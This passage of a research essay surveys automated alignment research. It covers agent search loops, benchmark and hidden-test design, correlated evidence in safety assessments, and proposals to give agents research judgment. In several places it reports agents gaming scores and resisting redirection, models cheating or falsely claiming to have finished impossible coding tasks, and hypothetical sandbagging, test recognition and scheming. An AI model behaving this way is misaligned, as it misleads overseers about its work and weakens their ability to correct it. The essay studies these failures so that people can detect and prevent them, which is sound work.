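People can only direct work they understand, and each instruction now sets off more of it. Among 22 of the people developing Atria Dawn, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 between 7 August and 4 September 2026. The developers write that the agent work behind a single decision is now too much for anyone to check in detail, and they worry that people may become reviewers who can only say "yes".

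Exploratory work is the hardest for a human director to follow, according to *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda for keeping people involved. The director can check whether agents reached a known goal, such as a program that passes its tests, but following exploration requires knowing which decisions the agents made, which paths they abandoned, and which they never tried and why. The director also has to compare the branches and choose which to keep, and one early mistake can invalidate everything built on it. Based on one researcher's experience and conversations with others, the agenda reports that researchers already have trouble managing a handful of agents and fail to notice when agents cheat on a metric.

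*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* offers some firmer support. It describes long runs by small teams of Claude agents at Arcadia Impact. Each run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well thought everything had gone smoothly and missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the score. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the runs went on. In another run, the researchers noticed that agents were resubmitting the same work to exploit noise in the scoring and tried to redirect them, but the agents mostly kept following their original instruction to raise the score. A director can therefore understand a run correctly and still fail to change its course, though it might help to say in the original instructions that later ones take priority.

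Wen and colleagues spend far less time understanding and verifying their agents' ideas than they would need to come up with those ideas themselves. They do not expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

Other remedies would help the director see where to look. At Arcadia Impact, researchers copy an agent's conversation mid-run and ask the copy what it is trying to achieve. Another model then scores how well the answer and the agent's behaviour match the researcher's aim. These check-ins exposed the gaming that the researcher had missed, and also revealed useful work in a run that a researcher had written off. The team does not rely on them heavily, because an agent could lie in a check-in.

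Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies, and its accuracy would show how much information they had kept. Nobody appears to have tested this method on alignment research, and it would not reveal a mistake that the original studies shared.

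All of these remedies take some of the director's time or pass some of the judgment to another AI system. The speed-up formula assumes that judgment takes the same time however fast the agents work. If reading time grows with the agents' output, the real gain will be smaller than the table suggests, and directors who want to keep the gain will be tempted to read less.

### Where new directors would come from

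People often acquire research judgment by running experiments that fail and working out why, which is work that agents are now taking over. Atria Dawn's developers observed that lessons from trial and error still build up mainly in people, who carry them into the next project. Whatever an agent learned from a failed run stayed in that session or its records. If agents do most of the trial and error, fewer people may learn from it. Africa's advice to stop hiring for implementation would make this worse, since many junior researchers start with that work.

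Beginners could also get more practice if agents run the experiments. Wen and colleagues note that published papers usually leave out promising ideas that failed, while agents' logs record every dead end by default. A junior researcher could read about many failures in the time it once took to produce one, or practice predicting which experiments will work before seeing the results. Beginners might also choose research directions years earlier than they do now. But reading about a failed run may teach less than having to fix it, and none of these researchers has tested whether people who mainly direct agents develop good judgment.

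How much harm a shortage of trained people would do depends partly on how long the field will need human directors. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* argues that people should stay involved even if agents develop taste, because even the best researcher may drift from the original goal after working alone for long enough. A commenter replied that departing from the goal can be the whole point of research. If agents develop good judgment within a few years, the shortage may do little harm. If they don't, laboratories will need new directors and may have to leave some experiments to junior researchers, even when agents could run them more cheaply.

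## The case for letting agents search and having humans build the measurements

A laboratory that can't find enough good directors could try to rely less on their decisions. Researchers call a problem outcome-gradable if a program can score the results. On such a problem, agents can try hundreds of methods, most of them poor, and keep whichever scores best. On this view, agents don't need good judgment about methods, and people should spend their time designing the score.

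### Taste or diversity

Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. Wen and colleagues say that estimating how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct might sound very elegant but do worse than simply training the strong model on its own outputs. If taste means only picking directions that turn out to work, they write, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, suggests that agents might "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly.

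A commenter on *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* treats taste as what determines how much experimentation a given amount of progress takes. Suppose a good researcher's ideas work one time in five and an agent's work one time in fifty. The researcher needs about five attempts and the agent about fifty, so the agent is cheaper if each of its attempts costs less than a tenth as much. An agent with poor taste can therefore be the better choice when experiments are cheap and the score reliably picks out the idea that works.

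Experiments may not always be quick enough for agents to search this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the full paper on Anthropic's August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train on one GPU. Some failures may appear only after a model has been working for days, and testing a fix for those could take many long runs. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast whether a method will work before anyone runs it. But forecasting which experiments will work is a large part of what researchers mean by taste, so their proposal still requires the judgment that search was supposed to replace.

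### How the loop works

The agents hill-climb, repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise a score. In the version that Chen and colleagues built, each agent reads a shared survey of published methods and the results so far, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its top choice as a short paper. It must write the paper before training, so that it can't invent a rationale to fit the result. A monitoring model checks that the code matches the paper and breaks no rules. The agent then trains the target model and sends it to a separate program, which returns scores without revealing the test questions. The agent posts its score and code to a forum, where other agents can build on them, and starts again.

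For deception, the best method used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. One prompt might claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while the other named Canberra. The method trained the model to correct the first and go along with the second. Without the second prompt, the model could have learned to contradict everything it was told. The best idea from an experienced human researcher had the same core, training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. Both write-ups also cite some of the same papers. When a failure is this well studied, finding a decent fix probably doesn't take exceptional research taste.

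### Choosing a method and choosing a problem

Wen and colleagues' remark about diversity applies to choosing a method for a given problem. They define taste by the results of the chosen direction, which works only if someone has already decided which results count. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a team was right to study deception before sabotage.

Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because researchers had widely studied them and a deployed model could plausibly show them. Their definition of deception covers only statements that the model privately knows to be false, so an agent's score would not reveal misleading statements that are true. Chen and colleagues also matched each failure to a model that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every relevant benchmark, to leave room for improvement. That was sensible for an experiment, but a safety team would also want to know which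 failures matter most in the model it is about to release.

The same distinction applies to their test of human guidance, where the human ideas that failed to improve the agents' results were all proposed fixes for failures already on the list. This suggests that agents don't need human taste in methods on problems like these, but the test didn't measure whether they could have drawn up the list themselves.

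Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it hoped to get past this limit. If agents found a method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train agents on tasks that are harder to score, such as scoping a research project. Agents could then practise making some decisions about problems. So far the agents' most effective method has produced no statistically significant improvement on a production model, although Anthropic tested only one idea and thinks the trial's simple scoring may explain the result.

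### Why parallel agents settle on the same ideas

Diversity can replace taste only if the agents try different things, and left alone they tend not to. One reason is that they are usually copies of the same model and so start with the same guesses. Even different models resemble one another. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) cites research that found language models' outputs to be far more similar to each other than people's are, and a study of more than 70 models that attributes this similarity to training on human feedback.

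Agents also read the same literature. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods for flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that builds on a well-known 2023 paper. Agents can narrow the search further by talking to each other. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write more than 10,000 research proposals, and found that groups with denser communication converged sooner. Going from three agents to seven raised the estimated number of effectively distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

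The score then strengthens whatever preferences the agents began with. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which an agent edits the code that trains or prompts a small language model. The agent starts out favouring certain edits, such as changes to the learning rate. When some of these raise the score, the loop keeps them and the agent proposes more of the same. Over 500 rounds, the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 per cent, but the edits still looked different as text, so someone skimming the code would have seen no problem. By round 300, gains on the score the agent was optimising were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate tests.

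He and colleagues also ran a version that picked edits at random from a pool the model had written in the first round. It gained much less on the agent's own score, but a larger share of that gain carried over to the separate tests. Multiplying the gain by the share that carried over puts the random version's improvement on those tests at about 81 to 98 per cent of the ordinary loop's. This is fairly striking support for "just diversity", at least on small models with five-minute experiments. But a capable model wrote the pool, so the edits were probably sensible to begin with.

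### Keeping the search varied

The simplest remedy is to start the agents in different places, as Wen and colleagues did with some success. But when Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

The two results may differ for a few reasons. Chen and colleagues told their agents to implement a specific idea faithfully before changing it, whereas Wen and colleagues' agents started from loosely worded directions. Jailbreaks are also a well-studied problem, so the method everyone converges on may be a good one. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams of each type, while Wen and colleagues compared one team with another, so Chen and colleagues' result is more reliable for the problem they studied. However,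 they compared the teams on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for, and He and colleagues' results suggest that a narrow search mostly hurts performance on other tests.

He and colleagues tried to keep the agent's edits varied throughout the run. Their system favours kinds of edit that the agent has rarely used, and rejects any proposal too similar to the last 200 it accepted. With these two changes, 71 per cent of the gain carried over to separate tests, up from 44 per cent. Adding a periodic check against a separate test, and undoing recent changes when the two scores diverged too far, raised the share to 79 per cent. Making the model's output more random barely helped.

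Another option is to require novelty. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which an agent could train a proposal only if a judge model found it surprising. The scores matched or beat those of ordinary runs. In a separate audit, the resulting method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on flattery, so novelty is not a reliable measure of quality.

Cutting communication might also keep agents exploring different ideas, but it may worsen their results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the best method closed 17.1 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on flattery, against 23.3 per cent with the forum, though each figure comes from a single run and the difference could be chance. Wen and colleagues also warn against maintaining variety by mechanically mutating ideas according to their scores. An idea may fail only because of a bad setting, which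 an agent that reads the training logs can fix, while a mechanical search might drop the whole direction. So even a search that relies on volume benefits from some judgment about why ideas fail.

### What a good measure requires

Because agents are likely to exploit any flaw in the measure, Chen and colleagues had people inspect about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark. They checked that the answer key was right, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that bad answers showed the failure being measured rather than a misunderstanding of the question.

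A good measure needs several benchmarks from different sources. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues' set included a string of text designed to confuse the model, a role-play and a reworded request. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They then took the geometric mean of the shares, multiplying them together and taking the corresponding root. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing well on the rest.

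Chen and colleagues tested what happens without this protection. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing) closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2.0 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on a third. A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave similar results.

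The agents' methods also need to be tested on a benchmark the agents never see. Chen and colleagues required this hidden benchmark to involve the same failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, the hidden test had the model act as an agent using tools. A modest change of setting may not be enough, because the same shortcut can work in both settings. Some of the agents in Wen and colleagues' study exploited patterns in the maths and coding data, and the resulting methods still passed on harder problems from the same domains. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

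A hidden test also becomes less reliable the more people use it to choose between methods, because the method with the best hidden score may just have been lucky on that test. Chen et al. used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they saved another check, Petri, for the end. Petri is an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another. He et al. also held back a set of tests that no part of their loop read, and used it once per run.

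Finally, the measure has to catch side effects. In longer runs that tackled ten failures at once, Chen and colleagues scored models with Petri and added these checks:

| How a model could score well without becoming safer | Check |
|---|---|
| It refuses harmless requests | A judge model rates unnecessary refusals |
| It recognises that it is in a test | A judge model rates signs of recognition |
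| It produces babble, which contains nothing harmful | A rule counts very short or repetitive answers |
| It improves on one failure and gets worse on another | No failure may get significantly worse |

The check on refusals mattered most. In the run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the refusal check, the search would have picked a method that scored 48.0 but produced a model that refused too many harmless requests.

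A check can miss real damage if its sample is too small. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities. Yet all ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They passed because the test used 200 prompts, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. People also had to choose the formula for combining the ten failures, and it gives an improvement on child safety the same weight as an equal improvement on flattery.

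### Failures that have no benchmark

Chen and colleagues wrote in the title of their blog post that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures". The paper's title limits this to "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. They could still become dangerous in a more capable successor, and agents working on them would have no score to improve.

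Rare failures are hard to detect even when someone has thought of them. Each audit in the ten-failure runs consisted of 548 conversations. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, such an audit has roughly a 1 in 1,800 chance of catching it, yet a popular model might do it every day. Chen and colleagues call for better ways to estimate such small probabilities, so that agents could work on reducing them.

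They also propose training a model to forecast new or rare failures. It would learn from earlier generations of AI models, predicting each one's failures from what developers knew when they had only its predecessor. Developers could then build tests for the likeliest failures in advance, or remove risky training data. They could also check the forecasts against a generation held back from training. But there are few generations to learn from, and the record contains only failures that somebody noticed. I expect a forecaster would be better at predicting that a known fault will grow than at anticipating a new one.

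Their other proposal is to turn observed failures into tests. Given a few transcripts of a new failure, a system would generate realistic scenarios that reliably provoke it and that the model can't easily recognise as tests. This could save people a lot of work. But a test built from a handful of transcripts may have the same weakness as a single benchmark, with agents learning to fix those cases and little else. Somebody also has to recognise the first transcript as a failure, which is easy if the model threatens a user but harder if it describes a missed sales target as "broadly in line with expectations".

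## The case that fast automated research breeds false confidence

Agents that search well can soon give a safety team hundreds of good results, and the team then has to decide what those results imply about the model it wants to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people and agents could produce research that looks convincing, wrongly conclude from it that the next AI system is safe, and release that system.

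Bowkis and colleagues accept that a scheming agent could sabotage the research, and that agents and people might never find a way to align the next system, but they set both possibilities aside. A team that finds no solution knows it has failed and can hold the system back, whereas a team that has made mistakes without noticing them thinks it has succeeded. A laboratory would face this problem even if it could prove that its research agents had no hidden objective.

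### From a fuzzy judgment to a mistaken release

An automated alignment programme has to end in an overall safety assessment, the combined estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe. This could be a formal safety case, a collection of test results, one person's opinion or even a survey of research staff. It has to be calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 systems rated 99 per cent likely to be safe are safe. The estimated risk also has to be low, since even an accurate estimate that a system is 60 per cent likely to be safe wouldn't justify releasing it. If the next system will do alignment research itself, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research, so a mistake about one generation can weaken the assessment of the next.

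The assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Researchers must decide what each proxy implies about the system and how to combine many such results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that whole scientific fields have made poor judgments of this kind. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

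Errors in these judgments can easily survive review. Developers train agents partly on people's ratings of the agents' work, so agents learn to make whatever mistakes the raters overlook. People with the same blind spots then review the research.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Physicists had 18 years between Michelson and Morley's result and Einstein's theory, and believing in the aether did little harm in the meantime. Alignment researchers may not get a second try. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. Giving a drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. The direct test of a superintelligent system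 would be to release it.

This last premise is much more plausible for future systems than for present ones. Developers can see today's models misbehave, correct them and try again. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning. They worry that methods tested on these models may stop working on systems that exceed human abilities. A more capable system would have more ways to misbehave, such as manipulating its own training, and agents would design experiments that are more elaborate and harder for people to check.

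### Why AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more of the errors in AI research:

1. Training rewards work that looks right. Suppose reviewers always notice a missing control test but rarely notice an unrealistic scenario. Agents trained on their ratings will learn to include the control test and won't learn to fix the scenarios.
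2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. Besides giving away a test in a file name, an agent might give it away in its prose. Models can recognise authorship from subtle clues, so a model might realise that another AI had written the "email from a manager" in its test. A human reviewer would see an ordinary email.
3. Agents make similar mistakes. If developers train all their agents against one reward model (an AI system that scores answers during training), the agents inherit its biases. If it favours confident conclusions, they may all overstate ambiguous results, and an agent checking the others' work may see nothing wrong.
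4. Agents produce much more research. Ten studies make 45 pairs that might share a hidden assumption, while a thousand studies make nearly half a million. Reviewers who have to rush through them are also more likely to miss mistakes within a single study.
5. People may be unable to follow the reasoning. An agent might judge a system safe because of a pattern it has learned from vast amounts of data, or by using concepts that people don't have. Reviewers then couldn't find the step that was wrong.

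Errors would spread further if agents also designed the measurements. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, people designed the score that the agents tried to raise. If agents designed such a score and reviewers missed a flaw in it, the flaw would affect every study that used the score.

The five reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones. Some strange errors may also be easy to remove once someone finds the first example. A simple program could check every experiment for revealing file names, which is easier than searching a thousand human studies for wishful thinking.

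### When the studies are right and the total is wrong

A safety assessment can fail because a single study is wrong, for example when a model recognises that it is being tested. It can also fail if every study is right but the team combines them badly.

Suppose a team thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and tests it in ten studies. A safe model would pass each study 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent of the time. Each pass is therefore three times likelier if the model is safe. The model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, the team multiplies its odds by three for each one:

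3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

The chance that the model is unsafe seems to be about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten studies rely on the same flawed proxy, such as a deception test that catches false statements but misses true, misleading ones. A model that passes the test once will pass it every time, so the other nine passes add no evidence. The odds that the model is safe are then only 3 to 1, so the chance that it is unsafe is one in four.

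In practice the team wouldn't know whether the studies shared a flaw. The table uses illustrative figures to show how much confidence the same ten passes justify if the team starts with some suspicion that the ten studies are either all sound or all flawed.

| Chance that all ten studies share the flaw | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 to 1 | About 1 in 59,000 |
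| 1 per cent | About 118 to 1 | About 1 in 120 |
| 10 per cent | About 13 to 1 | About 1 in 14 |
| Certain | 3 to 1 | 1 in 4 |

Even a 1 per cent suspicion that the studies are repeating one another removes almost all of the apparent certainty, and more studies of the same kind can weaken the evidence further. A safe model should fail about one study in ten by chance, so thirty passes in a row would suggest such repetition. With the same 1 per cent suspicion at the start, thirty passes would give odds of only about 17 to 1 that the model is safe.

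Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of why agents behave as they do. A careful reader might notice that, but other connections are harder to find. Studies can be related as a group even when no two of them are. For instance, if you toss two coins and note whether they match, no one of the three facts helps you predict another, but any two determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

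A team could avoid much of this by basing its assessment on a few key studies. But if an agent picks those studies from thousands, the team has to trust the agent's judgment about which ones matter, and that judgment may be poor.

### Fast work on poorly chosen problems

A research programme can also mislead people by studying the wrong problems, even if all its studies and calculations are correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to be bad at judging this too, both whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole covers enough ground.

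Suppose agents spend three months making a model less prone to flattery, when its more serious fault is hiding its mistakes from its overseers. The laboratory loses the computing power and, probably more importantly, the time its researchers spent reading the results. The work on flattery also produces scores and clear next steps, so it attracts further studies, while hidden mistakes, which have no benchmark, get little attention. By the release date, the team has many successful experiments that are each accurate but together make the model look much better understood than it is.

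Wei Dai makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow a release until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release a system without solving it. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai therefore thinks work on highly legible problems may do little to prevent catastrophe, or may even make it likelier, and that making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it.

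Dai's argument was about how people choose their work, and came after hearing that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. It applies to agents at least as well, since people usually already understand a problem that has a benchmark. One of the obscure problems on Dai's list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, is that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy before people can rely on them for safety research.

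The argument depends on what a company would do if the legible problem stayed unsolved. Suppose a model carries a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe from a fault that everyone can see and a 6 per cent risk from one that nobody has noticed. If the company is holding the model back because of the legible fault and agents fix it, the company releases a model with a 6 per cent risk. If the company would have released the model anyway, the same fix cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 6.

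Several people who replied to Dai doubted that companies would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot Grok. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* argued that investors would pressure a worried leader who slowed down, and that the leader might be replaced or lose to a competitor. But another commenter thought current models weren't that dangerous, in which case their release tells us little about what a company would do with a dangerous one. Dai replied that the argument still holds for whichever problems would delay a release.

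Other replies defended work on legible problems. One defence, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that researchers may need to align current models first to learn how to align stronger ones. Another commenter argued that a problem is easiest to solve once it has become legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in experiments, so those who move on at that point give up their best chance of solving it. A third commenter, more pessimistic than Dai, argued that progress on legible problems often makes the hidden ones worse. The main example was training on human feedback, which is also how Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to learn which errors people miss.

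The replies show that fixing visible faults can be good or bad, depending on how the company makes its release decisions. The damage from a misleading safety assessment also depends on those decisions, and is greatest when the company would otherwise have waited. The assessment does less damage if the company planned to release the system regardless, although it might still reassure regulators.

### Whether human research does any better

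People, too, have combined correlated evidence badly. A comment on Bowkis and colleagues' summary of their paper gives the example of the analysts who priced bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. They used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely the loans were to fail together. Each model was reasonable on its own terms, but the combined position was disastrous when house prices fell. The commenter doubts that better arithmetic would have helped, because the analysts had already settled which evidence counted.

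The same comment cites aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers had asked whether the system met its specification, but other questions mattered too. Researchers from outside engineering who studied human behaviour introduced the idea of mode confusion, in which pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing. An alignment programme staffed by copies of one model might have no such outsiders.

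Bowkis and colleagues accept that people working without agents would also make undetected errors, so their case against automation depends on how much worse agents are. Carlsmith's point about people's good record with normal science counts against that case, but people built much of that record in fields where later experiments could expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that self-correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

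Another commenter on the summary argues that errors would not lead to false confidence, because people who know that AI research is unreliable will give it less weight, even if they can't tell which parts are wrong. The commenter imagines millions of AI papers that look as good as human ones but change people's minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. The main harm would then be lost productivity, and people would mostly keep the opinions they started with.

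The figures in the table partly support this. A team that is even slightly suspicious would end up with odds far below 59,049 to 1. But distrusting each study a little wouldn't be enough if the team still treated the ten as independent. If it counted each pass as only twice as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, instead of three times, ten passes would still give odds of 1,024 to 1. The commenter also admits that people may give too much weight to results that confirm what they believe, and a company eager to release a model would be especially prone to this.

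### Checks that could break the chain

One check of a different kind can provide more evidence than many repeats. In the example with ten studies and a shared flaw, the odds were 3 to 1. Passing one independent test of the same strength would raise them to 9 to 1, a larger increase than the last nine studies produced together. In Anthropic's August study, for example, other benchmarks revealed the weakness of the prompt-injection method.

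Independent checks are hard to find. A laboratory could ask another company's model to review the research, have people repeat a sample of the experiments, or examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour. Each could catch errors that the others miss. But more behavioural tests won't help if the model can recognise every kind, and reviewers from different companies may share assumptions about what to look for.

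One reply to Bowkis and colleagues' summary describes prototypes of a tool that would make shared assumptions easier to see. Each project would begin with a written contract stating its hypothesis, and anyone could rerun its experiments with one click. The display would show which projects used the same dataset, so that a fault in the data would cast doubt on all of them. A second agent would try to disprove each result. Its developer hasn't yet found a version more useful than their ordinary way of working with agents.

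A commenter who tests physical systems such as robots suggests borrowing a method from engineering, in which testers list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and keep searching for situations they left off the list. This replaces one vague judgment about whether a system is safe with several that people can check. The commenter acknowledges that the method can't show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment and doesn't help with combining correlated evidence. It would help most with ordinary faults and least with a system that behaves differently because someone is testing it.

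Another commenter thinks Bowkis and colleagues are criticising the wrong plan. Many people hope that AI will build a whole theory of alignment, with new concepts, and not just collect tests of the next model. A proof would avoid some of the problems of adding up evidence. But someone would still have to judge whether the theory's definitions matched the real system, and people might not be able to follow its reasoning.

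### How much current models show

Bowkis and colleagues cite signs that models already produce work that looks better than it is. In tests with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Models also write convincing but false mathematical proofs. These failures seem to get worse as tasks get harder, which is worrying because alignment research includes some very hard tasks.

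This is good evidence that models make errors, but weaker evidence that the errors will survive review. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of them are fairly easy to catch at present. Testers knew that the coding tasks were impossible, so any claim of success had to be false. Impossible tasks are also an extreme case, so the two rates can't be applied to ordinary research. Finally, the argument depends most on models sincerely misjudging what an experiment means, which is different from lying about finishing the work.

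The gaming that a researcher missed at Arcadia Impact comes closer, but it is only one case, and the team's check-ins exposed it.

One participant in a discussion of *Automation collapse*, a post about validating automated safety work by testing it, wrote that there were no well-developed arguments that people could recognise when such work was correct. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would provide some evidence. One team would have agents hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of other agents. The results would show which kinds of error escape which kinds of review. But planted errors may differ from those that agents make by accident, so reviewers would also need to look for natural errors in studies whose questions later work had answered.

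## The case for giving agents judgment as well

Close direction, careful scoring and independent checks all work around agents' poor judgment. Developers could also train agents to judge research better, and let them set the research agenda only once that has worked. People who favour this worry that laboratories will eventually stop waiting for humans to direct research, whether or not agents are ready to replace them.

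### Why human direction may not last

The labs already fear that human-run safety work will fall behind once AI speeds up capabilities research. Carlsmith hopes for a similar feedback loop in which AI systems that people can use safely speed up safety research, and that research lets people safely use more capable systems. Without this loop, he expects disaster unless the problem turns out to need little work or developers deliberately hold back.

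Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* applies similar reasoning to decisions in general. As AI improves, not deferring to it becomes less practical and a greater competitive disadvantage. Deferring means letting AI systems do almost all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. If developers plan to defer, Redwood thinks it safest to use systems only slightly more capable than safety research, implementation and strategy require. An agent that runs experiments well but chooses them badly wouldn't qualify, because the work includes strategy.

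Competition could force companies to decide early whether to let agents direct research. Having humans direct the work limits how much agents can speed it up, and a rival could avoid that limit by leaving the research choices to agents. The rival's agents might waste most of their experiments, but a company that fears falling behind may copy the rival anyway.

### Experiments first, concepts later

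Carlsmith wants developers to aim for an alignment MVP, or minimum viable product, a phrase he takes from Leike. He means an AI system that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence alone could also build the MVP and then have its help. They could read its work as it appeared and step in when they found a problem, so they wouldn't have to hand everything over to it.

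On his route, developers first automate the research that they can check with experiments or formal proofs, then use the automated labour to work out how AI can safely do conceptual research. This need not be circular, since someone could build a system that does physics without first doing much physics. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can reach the MVP without major conceptual advances that no experiment could test. He accepts that he could be wrong, and that any safety case for the MVP would be partly conceptual.

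Much of the automated labour would go into testing ways of evaluating research:

- One AI system argues for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong one. If a judge who doesn't know the subject usually picks the right answer, that form of debate works.
- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reach the same results with the model's help.
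- Researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and find people who miss them. Those people try again with AI help.
- Agents predict what will happen in a simulated society, and the researchers run the simulation to find out.

Agents could run many of these experiments without much research taste because the answers are known. The conceptual work that matters most for alignment has no known answers, and success on string theory might not carry over to it.

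The first step of Carlsmith's route is also more demanding than it looks, because it would need agents that can decide which experiment to run next and what a surprising result means. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran only had to raise scores that people had chosen. Ordinary science also involves hidden conceptual work, as the neurotransmitter example showed. A LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's essay concludes that feedback from experiments and proofs can't produce a good researcher, except by luck.

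Experiments give agents some feedback on their research judgment, since an agent that keeps proposing uninformative studies will produce few useful results. But this feedback mostly helps with choices within a line of work, and much less with choosing the line of work itself.

Carlsmith also describes practical obstacles. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to grade new work. Developers might also fail to devote enough computing power or staff time to automating alignment research, or might run out of time. He thinks trying to automate it during a rapid acceleration in AI would be extremely dangerous, so he wants developers to be able to slow down even if the automation succeeds.

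### Judging the work and judging the worker

A reader can check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by asking about the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how it was reviewed. Carlsmith calls the first kind of check output-focused and the second process-focused. People usually combine them. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent one. But that reasoning would fail if the suspect were a superintelligence.

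People can start evaluating an agent's research by reading it as they would a colleague's. But they know less about the agent than about a colleague, who is probably trying to do good work. AI systems can help by imitating expert judgments at greater speed, arguing both sides of a question or applying written principles. Developers can also use a large, expensive team of agents to evaluate a few pieces of work thoroughly, then train a cheaper model to reproduce the team's verdicts. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can make up for every lack of expertise. A crowd of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them. For his purposes, though, evaluators need only recognise work at the level of the best human experts, which is easier than evaluating work beyond it.

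Evaluating the process means predicting how an agent will behave where people can't grade its work. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. If they train a model on level 1 and it does well when tested on level 2, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. For research judgment, the easier level might be choosing the next experiment in a finished project, and the harder one choosing a whole research programme.

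Developers can also examine a model's internals for signs of what it is trying to do. With good enough tools, they could learn that an agent was doing its best to produce the research they wanted, even if they couldn't evaluate the result. This would be valuable evidence about its motives, but an agent can try hard and still have poor judgment.

A scheming agent might also have good judgment and hide it, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith warns that this could happen even if people catch every attempt at sabotage. An agent that withheld its best research directions would look much like one that never had good ones. Carlsmith thinks current models are quite unlikely to be scheming and that the first automated researchers may not be either, especially if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. If they are scheming, he would rather detect and prevent it than try to get useful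 research from them, which he regards as a frightening last resort.

### Can flawed graders train good researchers?

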